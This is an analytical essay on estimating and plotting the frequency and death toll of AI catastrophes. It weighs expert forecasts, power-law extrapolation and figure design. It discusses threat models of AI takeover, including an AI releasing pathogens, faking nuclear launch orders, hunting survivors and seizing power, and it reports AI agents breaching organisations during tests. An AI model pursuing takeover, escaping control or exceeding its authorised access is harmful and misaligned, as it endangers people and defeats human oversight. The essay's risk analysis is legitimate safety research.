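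One critic in the *Notes* discussion drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that an AI only a little smarter than humanity has to fear missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, so it would do best to release a lethal virus as soon as it has enough robots to manage without people. Greenblatt replied that mass killing would provoke a stronger response while the AI could be quietly building power, and would add little once it had that power. He also asked whether killing 90% of people instead of 30% would improve an AI's chances at all. If not, an AI that kills for advantage has a reason to stop partway.

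A nuclear war that an AI provoked, perhaps by faking launch orders, would also have a death toll between the two extremes. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear exchange would kill fewer than 25% of people, which is up to 2 billion. A participant in a separate discussion of the subject listed wars with weapons of mass destruction, massacres in countries under an AI's control and environmental damage from competing AIs, and guessed that death tolls in such cases would centre on about a billion. A war that killed the same share of humanity as the Second World War would kill about 300 million people today. Levin's 8% is consistent with these scenarios only if they are rare or usually escalate until nobody is left.

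Takeovers with few deaths are possible too. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, cites the 1973 Chilean coup as a precedent for sudden loss of control. The dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years and reportedly killed thousands of people, in a country of about ten million. Greenblatt found coups moderately persuasive evidence that seizing power need not involve mass killing. His critics objected that coup leaders fear sanctions and want a population to rule, while an AI that can run the economy by itself may care about neither. This is a good reason to expect less restraint from such an AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would have a reason to kill.

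Levin's point about collapsing defences explains why deaths can rise suddenly, but not why they would go on rising to 100%. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's people, close to the middle of the range, even though they had almost no effective medicine. An adversary that kept hunting survivors after the defences failed could push the toll higher. So the argument depends on the AI wanting everyone dead, which brings back the disagreement about its motives.

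The incidents of 2026 do not help decide between Levin's and Greenblatt's views. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. As far as anyone knows, nobody died, which both Levin and Greenblatt would expect of systems that people could still stop.

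### Airliners and overkill

Levin's "roughly half" for airliners is a rule of thumb, and the share depends on which accidents one counts. Including flights on which turbulence killed a single passenger lowers it, and including small commuter aircraft probably raises it. Some crashes have intermediate tolls. In December 2024, an Azerbaijan Airlines crash killed 38 of the 67 people aboard, and four days later a Jeju Air crash killed 179 of 181. The second crash clearly belongs to the upper cluster, but the same survival rate in a population of 8 billion would leave about 88 million people alive.

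So even a good fit with aviation would support a cluster near the top of the axis more than a point mass exactly at the world population. The physical reason for the airliner pattern also applies poorly to humanity. Everyone aboard goes through the same impact within seconds, while humanity lives on six continents, on islands, at sea and underground. An AI would have to create an equivalent of that single impact, perhaps by releasing several pathogens everywhere at once. In one respect the analogy understates Levin's case, because a hostile AI, unlike a crashed aircraft, could search for survivors.

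His remark about overkill is the stronger half of the argument, and it does not depend on the aircraft example. Suppose an AI's lethal capacity, the number of people it could kill if the population were unlimited, is equally likely to fall in each factor-of-ten range from 1 to a quadrillion (10^15). Any capacity above 8 billion would kill everyone, as with the largest asteroids.

| Outcome | Capacity up to 10^15 | Capacity up to 10^10 | Levin |
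|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1% die | 53% | 79% | 63% |
| 1% to 99% die | 13% | 20% | 8% |
| More than 99% die | 34% | 1% | 29% |

The first column is close to Levin's numbers, although nothing in the model makes it hard to kill half of humanity. The lump at the right-hand end comes entirely from capacities far beyond what extinction requires, and it nearly vanishes when the range of capacities stops at 10 billion. The model also leaves no gap in the middle of a logarithmic axis. Each factor of ten below the lump has the same probability, so the curve falls steadily from one death to 8 billion and then drops.

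The weak point in both columns is the assumption that an AI would use its full capacity. Levin notes that within a few decades of Hiroshima, people could destroy a city centre tens of thousands of times over. Nobody has destroyed one with a nuclear weapon since 1945.

His argument about irrationality is relevant here because a deranged AI might not hold back as governments have. Irrationality does raise the chance that a successful takeover ends in extinction, and Greenblatt already counts it among the reasons why a small motive to spare people might fail. But a deranged AI could also plan badly, lose halfway through or stop for no reason. Irrationality therefore makes outcomes harder to predict, and it gives little support to the claim that death tolls between a few people and nearly everyone are unlikely.

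### How much the disagreement changes the curve

Levin's 29% for extinction or near-extinction apparently covers all futures, while Greenblatt's 25% covers only those with a takeover. Given takeover, Levin's implied figure is 78%, about three times Greenblatt's. Both figures are large, and the more interesting difference is in the probability of intermediate death tolls.

Greenblatt does not give a probability that a takeover kills between 1% and 99% of people, but we can estimate it roughly from his averages. Suppose that takeovers in this middle range kill half of humanity on average, as Levin's arithmetic seems to assume. Greenblatt expects takeovers without extinction to kill 35% of people on average, so about 70% of them would have to fall in the middle range. That is 52% of all takeovers, compared with 22% for Levin.

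This gap would look small on the plot. For takeovers alone, Levin's curve falls by a factor of about 1.3 between 80 million and 8 billion deaths, and Greenblatt's by a factor of about 3. A criterion line with a slope of 1 falls by a factor of 100 over the same range. Both curves are much flatter than the line, and both end in a large drop. Even if Levin's arguments that intermediate death tolls are unlikely fail to convince, the curve is still nearly flat over this range as long as extinction makes up at least a quarter of takeovers.

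### Gradual loss of control

Levin and Greenblatt both picture AIs that seize power, but people might instead lose control through many smaller changes. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts sudden, "decisive" catastrophes with "accumulative" ones, in which AI-related disruptions weaken a society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's example, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, convincing fakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, and rival blocs have split the world economy. Then a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

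Kasirzadeh's scenario has no single AI that people either stop or fail to stop, so Levin's argument from resistance does not apply. Blackouts, shortages and wars could kill almost any number of people, and Kasirzadeh gives no death toll. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without anything like extinction, and replies that today's world is far more tightly connected. Her example is COVID-19, a regional outbreak that disrupted economies everywhere. This explains how a collapse could become global, but not why it would kill the last survivors. COVID-19 reached nearly every country but killed well under 1% of the world's population.

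*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower process that needs no single leap in AI capability. As machines replace people in work, culture and government, institutions depend on people less and gradually stop serving them. This could kill few people or very many. Chin maps both a sudden route, which ends in human extinction, and a gradual one, in which people lose their jobs, cannot afford the basics of survival and lose their autonomy.

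However, a gradual cause does not guarantee a smooth spread of outcomes. Chin draws a parallel with the Flash Crash of 2010. Traders had taken years to hand their work to algorithms, but automated trading then erased almost $1 trillion from American share values and the market rebounded, all in less than half an hour. Kasirzadeh likewise expects thresholds beyond which a small shock has very large effects. If societies have such thresholds, death tolls could still cluster at small and enormous values, for much the same reason as in the early asteroid estimates.

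Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection to both gradual accounts, which is that their feedback loops only ever make matters worse and their societies slide towards disaster without serious opposition. He expects people to organise, resist and fight one another over AI, possibly before the most capable systems exist, because people act on what they believe is coming. For example, customers who expect their bank to fail can bring it down by withdrawing their money, even if it was sound. Like Levin, Jedlička thinks people would fight back, but he concludes that history could then branch, reverse or break off in many directions.

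Conflicts of that kind could kill thousands or millions of people without any AI taking power, and an analyst can add them to the list of scenarios like any other accident. If the worked example included a war over AI that killed a million people and had the same frequency as extinction, the curve would be about twice as high from 100 deaths to a million, then drop to the original plateau.

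## Where could a number for the mass come from?

The worked example used an extinction frequency of 10^-4 a year because that made the arithmetic easy. An analyst drawing a real curve would have to justify the number. Researchers have estimated it by asking experts, by extrapolating from the record of smaller disasters to one that kills the whole world population, and by multiplying the probabilities of the steps by which AI could kill everyone. The estimates differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

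### Reading a survey as a curve

If an expert gives a probability p that some cause will kill at least a million people before 2100, the formula F = −ln(1 − p)/t converts it to a yearly frequency, where t is the number of years until 2100. This gives one point on an F-N curve. The expert's probabilities for a billion deaths and for extinction give two more.

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) put such questions to participants at a conference in Oxford for their *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*. The table shows the median answers for five causes and the slopes of the curves those answers imply, counting extinction as 8 billion deaths.

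| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction | Slope, 1 million to 1 billion | Slope, 1 billion to extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| Nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% | 0.18 | 1.1 |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 0.42 | 2.2 |

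AI and natural pandemics have the same median at a billion deaths, 5% over 92 years, which is a frequency of about 0.00056 a year. For AI, the frequency is only twice as high at a million deaths and is still 0.00056 at extinction, so the curve is level at the right-hand end and then drops, much like the worked example but with a mass more than five times as large. For natural pandemics, however, the frequency falls about a hundredfold between a billion deaths and extinction.

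The two rows measure slightly different things. For pandemics, Sandberg and Bostrom asked about the single biggest one, which is what the formula needs, because the biggest event reaches N deaths exactly when at least one event does. For AI, they asked about the total number killed, so a respondent could count deaths from many small accidents toward a million. This can only make the left-hand end of the AI curve too high, so a curve of single events would be at least as flat.

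The flat stretch from a billion deaths to extinction is weaker evidence than it looks, because the medians come from separate questions. Suppose one respondent gives 5% for a billion deaths and 1% for extinction, a second gives 5% for both, and a third gives 20% and 10%. Both medians are 5%, but two of the three respondents think AI could kill a billion people and leave survivors.

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, although some respondents may have meant a blank as zero. If a third of the participants had done so for extinction, the true median would be the 25th percentile of the remaining answers.

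### The 2022 tournament

The largest later exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Some of its 169 participants were experts on particular risks, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts over a year or two. They discussed the questions in teams and could earn money for good forecasts and persuasive arguments. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median forecasts for AI.

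The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. On the plot, these are points at 800 million and almost exactly 8 billion deaths, a factor of ten apart on the horizontal axis.

| Forecasters | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophe, per year | Extinction, per year | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
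| AI experts | 12% | 3% | 1.6 × 10^-3 | 3.9 × 10^-4 | 0.62 |
| Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 2.8 × 10^-4 | 4.9 × 10^-5 | 0.75 |
| Top fifth of AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 3.9 × 10^-4 | 3.1 × 10^-5 | 1.1 |
| Top fifth of superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% | 2.4 × 10^-4 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 1.3 |

The first two rows have slopes below 1. From catastrophe to extinction, the experts' frequency falls about fourfold and the superforecasters' nearly sixfold, while a criterion line with a slope of 1 would fall tenfold. The superforecasters' curves for other causes are much steeper. They forecast a 4% chance of catastrophe from nuclear weapons and a 0.074% chance of extinction, a 55-fold fall, and for natural diseases the fall was more than 500-fold.

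The "top fifth" were the people who best predicted what other participants would forecast. The institute rewarded this skill because nobody can check a forecast for 2100 today, and some evidence links the skill to accurate short-term forecasts. The top fifth's curves have slopes steeper than 1. These groups include only five AI experts and 16 superforecasters, so the slopes are uncertain, but an analyst could not claim that well-informed people agree on a slope below 1.

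The curve may fall between the two points because many forecasters thought that killing nearly everyone would be extremely hard. In the teams' written arguments, they said that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI would have little reason to spend effort hunting them down. Others replied that an AI could kill remote people too, by using up resources they need to survive or by making the Earth uninhabitable, for example by lowering its temperature.

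The experts' 12% and 3% give two points on the curve but don't determine its shape between them. The curve could decline steadily from 800 million deaths to 8 billion. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed about a billion people, it would instead drop early and then stay level until H.

The forecast chance of extinction per year also changes over time. Splitting the AI experts' forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100 into periods gives about 2.5 × 10^-5 per year up to 2030, 5.4 × 10^-4 from then until 2050, and 3.9 × 10^-4 afterwards. For the superforecasters, the yearly chance rises from about 10^-7 to 1.5 × 10^-5 and then 7 × 10^-5. The frequencies in the table are averages over 78 years, so a curve for 2027 would need a much smaller mass than a curve for 2060, even if both used the same people's forecasts.

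### Newer forecasts

The tournament ended a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest. The most recent severity forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed the institute's standing panel in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The institute also asked about AI causing the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, both if AI progress is slow until 2030 and if it is rapid.

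| Death of more than 10% of humanity because of AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These answers give a rough slope over a much longer stretch of the axis. Under rapid progress, the yearly frequency until 2050 is about 0.039 for the smaller event and 0.0021 for the catastrophe. The frequency falls 19-fold while the toll rises 16-million-fold, from 50 deaths to 800 million, so the average slope is 0.18. With slow progress it is 0.28. The true slope for deaths is probably lower, because many respondents had cyberattacks and infrastructure failures in mind, and such events could pass the $100 billion mark without killing 50 people. The panel's curve is therefore very flat on average. But the institute published no forecast for extinction with these results, so an analyst who uses them has to guess what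 happens in the last tenfold step, where the mass would be.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, fill part of this gap. A question there by a user named Tamay asked whether an AI catastrophe, if one occurs, would reduce the population by 95% or more, and in October 2024 the forecast was 65%. That would put most AI catastrophes to the right of 7.6 billion deaths on the plot, although up to 400 million people could survive them. Hadshar lists two older Metaculus forecasts, 3.99% for a population loss of more than 10% and 1.9% for extinction by 2100, which imply that about half of AI catastrophes end in extinction. In the tournament, the share was 25% for the AI experts and 18% for the superforecasters. Levin's estimates imply that 78% of disasters that kill at least 1% of people end in extinction or near-extinction.

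Other recent surveys are less useful here because their categories are too broad. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks. On average, they put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI systems with dangerous capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% if governments and companies took no extra precautions. But "catastrophic" began at a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable intangible harm, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy. The severity scale, published by MIT FutureTech, puts "more than 1 million deaths" in the same class as an existential threat to humanity. That class covers nearly four tenfold steps of the axis, and many of the outcomes in it involve no deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures are hard to compare with the tournament's, whose threshold was 800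 times higher.

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. People often quote the result as the chance of extinction, but it also covers disempowerment without deaths, which has no place on the plot. The survey therefore gives at most an upper limit for the mass, and nobody knows how much lower the answers would have been for extinction alone. Blank answers were a smaller problem than in 2008. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, says in its *FAQ* that at least 95% of respondents answered the extinction questions they received.

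### How much are the forecasts worth?

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them argue for eight weeks. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, and the median sceptic 0.12%. Neither group had moved much. The definition again went beyond extinction to include a population that stays below a million, or a world economy that stays tiny, for a million years.

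The same thing had happened in the tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), by Karger, Rosenberg and other organisers, reports that neither the specialists nor the superforecasters materially changed the other side's views in four months of discussion. A 20% chance over 77 years is about 0.003 a year, and a 0.12% chance is about 0.000016 a year, so the choice between the groups moves the plateau by a factor of nearly 200. The next section covers how to combine such forecasts.

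It would help if one of the groups had a better record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares tournament forecasts with the outcomes of the first 38 questions to be settled. Both groups underestimated AI progress. On average, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to the progress that happened on four tests of AI ability, and the experts gave it 24.6%. An AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by then.

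Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a participant's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much extinction risk they expected, so this does not clearly favour the people who worry more. Underestimating the speed of AI progress does matter for extinction forecasts, though. In a survey after the tournament, when forecasters assumed that AI able to replace human labour would exist by 2070, superforecasters raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

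The underlying difficulty is that feedback on accuracy comes slowly in this field (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). For extinction it never comes, since nobody would be left to score the forecast.

The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

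The same discussion covered a more alarming result. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of a percentage, their estimates were six orders of magnitude lower. An employee of the institute thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, because most of the experts had settled views and superforecasters are used to small probabilities. That is plausible, but even a shift a thousand times smaller would move the plateau by a factor of 1,000.

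### Extending the record of smaller disasters

Frequencies of wars, terrorist attacks and epidemics don't depend on anyone's opinion about AI. The F-N curves of such events are often close to straight lines on logarithmic axes, which means that the frequency roughly follows a power law, F(N) = k/N^b, where the slope is −b. An analyst can fit a line to recorded events and extend it to 8 billion deaths.

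Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie used the historical rate and damage of biological attacks to estimate the risk that bioweapons pose to human survival. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects many such comparisons for AI that outperforms people, including power-law estimates of the chance that bioterrorism or biological warfare kills 8 billion people. His highest figure for extinction threats of this kind, along with asteroids and exploding stars, is 0.056% in 50 years, or about 10^-5 a year.

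He also tried the method on AI itself, multiplying the frequency of "critical" AI incidents by the chance that such an incident kills 8 billion people. The exercise was rough. He described the distributions he used as "tenuous and poor fit", and his summary of the results gives a geometric mean (0.139%) higher than the maximum (0.104%), which is impossible.

A small error in the slope causes a large error in the estimated frequency when the line is extended. Suppose that disasters with at least 1,000 deaths happen once in ten years and that the slope, b, is 0.5. From 1,000 deaths to 8 billion, the toll rises 8-million-fold, so the frequency falls by a factor of about 2,800, to 3.5 × 10^-5 a year. With b at 0.4 the result is 1.7 × 10^-4, and with b at 0.6 it is 7 × 10^-6. Each increase of 0.1 in b lowers the estimate almost fivefold, and a record with few very large disasters can rarely determine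 b that precisely.

### What happens to the line at the world population

A power law has no upper limit, so the fitted line gives a frequency even for disasters with 20 billion deaths. Such disasters cannot happen, and the analyst must decide what to do with the frequency assigned to them.

One option is to cap the toll by counting every disaster to the right of H as killing exactly H people. This creates a point mass at H with a frequency equal to the height of the line there. Capping makes sense if the line measures the strength of the disaster, as in the earlier model of an AI with far more lethal capacity than it needs.

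Another option is to truncate the distribution at H, discarding disasters strong enough to kill more people than exist. The curve then falls to zero at H and there is no mass. In effect, the analyst assumes that these disasters cannot happen, but they are the ones that would cause extinction.

Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study extreme events, proposed a transformation instead. They stretch the axis so that H moves to infinity, replacing each toll N with

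z = L + H × ln((H − L)/(H − N)),

where L is the smallest toll in the data and ln is the natural logarithm. Small tolls hardly change: a million deaths becomes 1,000,063. But 4 billion becomes about 5.5 billion, 7.92 billion becomes about 37 billion, and H itself becomes infinite. The analyst fits the power law to the stretched tolls and then converts back, so the curve bends down smoothly as it approaches H. The underlying idea is that the last survivors are the hardest to kill.

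The table applies the three methods to the line with a slope of 0.5.

| Deaths | Capped | Truncated | Transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3.2 × 10^-3 | 3.1 × 10^-3 | 3.2 × 10^-3 |
| 800 million (10%) | 1.1 × 10^-4 | 7.6 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-4 |
| 4 billion (50%) | 5.0 × 10^-5 | 1.5 × 10^-5 | 4.2 × 10^-5 |
| 7.92 billion (99%) | 3.6 × 10^-5 | 1.8 × 10^-7 | 1.6 × 10^-5 |
| All but 5,000 people | 3.5 × 10^-5 | 1.1 × 10^-11 | 9.4 × 10^-6 |
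| Everyone | 3.5 × 10^-5 | 0 | 0 |

Past disasters give no basis for choosing among the three columns, because the columns nearly agree at every death toll seen so far. But at the tournament's threshold for extinction, a population below 5,000, the capped frequency is about 3 million times the truncated one.

The transformed curve drops more abruptly at the end than its formula suggests. It is still at 7 × 10^-6 with a single survivor and reaches zero at exactly H. On a plot, the drop is too narrow for its width to be visible, so it looks like a point mass of about 10^-5. If an analyst counts a few thousand survivors as extinction, capping and the transformation give answers within a factor of four of each other here.

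### A new cause leaves no trace in the record

A capped power law produces a mass, but its curve keeps falling at a slope of 0.5 all the way to H, with no plateau. Levin expects a different kind of mass, from a separate mechanism that adds extinctions without adding many disasters of intermediate size. Fitting smaller events can't detect such a mechanism.

Suppose two worlds have the same ordinary disasters, but one also has an extinction risk of 10^-4 a year. That world has a 99% chance of getting through a century without extinction, in which case its record would look just like the other's. Such a record would favour the world without the risk by a ratio of only 100 to 99. A century without extinction is strong evidence only against masses above about 0.03 a year, and it provides no evidence about a cause that appeared last year. Even the evidence against large masses is doubtful, since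 only people whose world survived can examine a record.

Asteroid researchers got round this problem by using a physical theory of the effects of dust in the stratosphere. That theory produced the jump in their early curve, which they could never have found by counting deaths from small impacts.

Freitas-Groff looked for cases in which something new and powerful had appeared, so that he would not have to compare AI to a war or an epidemic. One group was species that lived alongside a newly capable species, such as the large animals that died out after people arrived on their continents. The share that went extinct was as high as 67%. His weighted arithmetic mean was 6.7% and his weighted geometric mean was 0.5%, so the choice of average alone changed the answer by a factor of 13.

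Another group was inventions that people had feared. None has wiped out humanity, so he started from a prior, a probability distribution chosen before looking at the data. With his prior, the estimate after n harmless inventions is 0.5/(n + 1). A list of about 80 inventions gives 0.6%, the lowest of his figures, and a list of seven gives about 6%, close to the highest. The estimate therefore depends on which inventions the person drawing up the list counts as threatening.

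Taking all his comparisons together, he put the probability of extinction caused by AI by 2070 between one in 10,000 and one in six. Over 50 years, that is between 2 × 10^-6 and 3.6 × 10^-3 a year. Both tournament medians and the made-up mass in the worked example fall within this range. He described the work as rough and expected readers to adjust the figures.

### Building the number from scenarios

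If a theory of dust could supply the asteroid jump, a theory of how AI might kill everyone could supply the mass. The usual method is to break the story into steps and multiply their probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. A well-known example, by Joe Carlsmith, concerns AI systems that seek power. Hadshar gives his first four steps, with 2070 as the deadline:

| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps |
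|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems capable of seeking power | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% |
| Some deployed systems do so with very large effects, such as over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |

The product is 13.5%. Carlsmith puts the probability of an existential catastrophe at 5%, so the remaining steps have a joint probability of about 37%. His catastrophe is permanent disempowerment, so an analyst still needs the probability that it kills everyone. The mass would be about 0.00025 a year with Greenblatt's 25%, and about 0.0008 with the 78% implied by Levin's figures.

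A chain lets people argue about one step at a time. Someone who thinks 40% is too high for the difficulty of building safe systems can easily work out the effect of changing it. But people who are unsure about a step tend to choose a number near a half, and multiplying six such numbers gives a few percent whatever the subject. The chain also leaves out other routes to extinction, which an analyst would have to add.

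*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) splits the risk into four conditional probabilities. Its authors knew of no expert estimates of them, so they chose values to match overall risk estimates that various people already held. In one row, values of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 lead to a total risk of 0.38%, the superforecasters' median from the tournament. This is a reasonable way to illustrate a disagreement, but the 0.38% comes from the tournament, not the model.

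Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team write scenarios about AI and that insurance underwriters estimate a frequency and a range of losses for each one. The two groups would work independently and repeat the process. They base this on an exercise that American insurers carry out for terrorism, and the AI scenarios would be as detailed as the ones used there. In the government's 2024 request for data, for example, a car bomb spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, at a given hour and in a given wind, and each insurer has to estimate its losses.

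They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Each round moves some catastrophes from the third group to the second. They consider an estimate from the past record alone biased, because it leaves out everything that has not happened. They also expect detailed scenarios to curb excessive pessimism, because an underwriter who has to price an implausible story step by step will give it little weight.

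A vivid account of an AI takeover might raise an underwriter's estimate of its probability rather than lower it, because people tend to judge an event more probable when somebody spells out the ways it could happen. Sandberg and Bostrom list this "unpacking bias" among the likely faults of their survey. Keeping the people who write the accounts separate from the underwriters would not prevent it, since the underwriters would still read the accounts.

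So far the proposal consists of a mathematical model and a plan for an institution, and it gives no frequency for any AI catastrophe. Running it would require permanent teams and underwriters willing to put numbers on events that no insurer has ever paid for. Experiments can test some of the steps in a catastrophe scenario. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, in which teams playing terrorists planned biological attacks and language models made little difference to their plans. That result covers one step of one scenario, and only the models available at the time.

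For the bomb in Atlanta, underwriters spend most of their effort estimating the losses, which depend on how many buildings the caesium contaminates, how long businesses stay closed and how many workers need treatment. For extinction, the loss is fixed at H, so they would only have to estimate the frequency, but they have no claims, earlier cases or near misses of the same kind to base an estimate on.

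## How should the mass be drawn?

Readers will take the frequency of extinction from a figure, perhaps in a few seconds. We can compare the options for drawing it using the worked example, where ordinary accidents have a frequency of 10^-3/N a year and extinction has a frequency of 10^-4 a year. Suppose the plot is 15 centimetres wide and its horizontal axis runs from 1 death to 10 billion, so each factor of ten takes up 1.5 centimetres.

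### Four ways to show the same numbers

The most literal figure is the complete F-N curve with a dot at its right-hand corner labelled "Extinction, 10^-4 a year". The curve starts at 1.1 × 10^-3 a year for one death, passes 2 × 10^-4 at ten deaths and runs almost level from 100 deaths to 8 billion, where it drops off the bottom of the plot. Every height is correct, but the level stretch is nearly 12 centimetres long, about four-fifths of the plot, and the corner is 1.5 millimetres from the edge. Hardly any modelled events have death tolls in the level range, yet a reader who overlooks the dot could easily conclude that disasters with about a million deaths are common. A second label on the plateau, such as "almost all of these events are extinction", would help.

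A break in the horizontal axis gives extinction more room. The left-hand part of this figure shows ordinary accidents from one death to a million, as a straight line falling from 10^-3 to 10^-9 a year. Two slanted strokes mark the break, and beyond them is a column labelled "Everyone (8 billion)" with a dot at 10^-4. A dot works better than a bar because a bar's length, like that of the drop at H, would depend on where the vertical axis stopped. The figure makes it obvious that extinction is a separate event, not the tail of the accident curve. However, it has no place for a disaster that kills a billion people. This doesn't matter in the worked example, but an analyst who agrees with Greenblatt that many takeovers would kill some people and spare others would have nowhere to plot the outcomes that fall in the gap.

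A partition can also suggest that different rules apply on the other side. The US Bureau of Reclamation's old chart had a dashed vertical line marking off a "low probability high consequence box", where the principle of reducing risks as far as reasonably practicable specifically applied. The agency's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022) dropped the line because the agency now applies that principle everywhere on the chart.

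The analyst can instead leave the axis unbroken, draw the F-N curve for ordinary accidents only and add extinction as a single f-N dot. The curve falls as before, and the dot sits at the far right, at 8 billion deaths and 10^-4 a year. F and f are equal at H because no event can kill more than everyone, so the two kinds of plot can be combined there. Combining them is normally a mistake because F includes the frequency of larger events and f does not. If several scenarios end in extinction, the analyst has to add their frequencies and draw one dot, because splitting a risk into scenarios lowers the dots on any f-N plot.

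This figure separates the two sources of risk well. Safer machinery lowers only the line, and a lower chance of extinction lowers only the dot. The total is harder to see because readers have to add the line and the dot themselves. At ten deaths the line is at 10^-4, but events with ten or more deaths are twice as frequent as that.

The last option is to do without a plot. The Bureau of Reclamation regards its chart as a convenient visual aid with no deeper mathematical meaning, and says that comparing estimates with a limit "could just as easily be done in writing without using a plot". A table for the worked example needs only two rows.

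| Event | Frequency per year | Chance in 100 years | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accident with one or more deaths | 10^-3 | 9.5% | 0.023 |
| Extinction | 10^-4 | 1.0% | 800,000 |

The last column shows what readers cannot judge by eye from a logarithmic plot. The table omits the shape of the accident curve, and it would need more rows if intermediate disasters were likely.

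The best figure probably combines these options, with a solid line for the complete curve, a dashed line for ordinary accidents alone, a labelled dot at H, and the table underneath. The gap between the two lines shows how much of the curve's height at each death toll comes from extinction.

### An average that describes no event

Some dam regulators also summarise a whole facility as one dot. The *Risk-Informed Decision Making Guidelines* (2016) of FERC, the US commission that oversees hydropower dams, set the dot's horizontal position at the average deaths per failure, which is the expected deaths per year divided by the yearly probability of failure. According to FERC, this average tends to be close to the death toll of the most likely failures.

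The worked example shows how misleading that can be. Dividing 800,000 deaths a year by a frequency of 1.1 × 10^-3 per year puts the dot at about 727 million deaths. Ten out of eleven fatal events are ordinary accidents, which kill 23 people on average, and nearly all the others kill everyone. An ordinary accident with 727 million or more deaths would happen about once in 727 billion years.

The Bureau of Reclamation avoids the problem by plotting its summary marker by the frequency of failure and the expected deaths per year. A reader could still work out an average toll from the marker's position, but the agency does not use that number, which it considers uninformative because a dam "cannot fail in an 'average' manner". An average toll is also uninformative for an AI that either harms a few people or kills everyone.

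### Half of humanity and all of humanity

On a logarithmic axis, a doubling covers only 0.3 of a factor-of-ten step. On the 15-centimetre plot, 4 billion and 8 billion deaths are therefore 4.5 millimetres apart, a tenth of the distance from one death to 1,000. The points for 99% of people dying and everyone dying are 0.07 millimetres apart, less than the width of a printed line. If 5,000 people survived, the point would be 4 nanometres to the left of extinction. People who disagree about whether a takeover would kill half of humanity or all of it will therefore draw almost the same figure.

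An axis can separate these outcomes if it shows the odds of dying instead of the number of deaths. If q is the fraction of people killed, the position on such an axis is

x = log(q / (1 − q)) = log(N / (H − N)),

with logarithms to base 10. This is the log-odds of the fraction killed, or the logarithm of the number of dead people per survivor.

| People killed | Survivors | Position on the usual axis, log N | Position on the log-odds axis |
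|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 billion, less one | 0 | −9.90 |
| 1 million | 7.999 billion | 6.00 | −3.90 |
| 80 million (1%) | 7.92 billion | 7.90 | −2.00 |
| 4 billion (50%) | 4 billion | 9.60 | 0 |
| 7.92 billion (99%) | 80 million | 9.90 | 2.00 |
| All but 5,000 | 5,000 | 9.90 | 6.20 |
| Everyone | 0 | 9.90 | infinite |

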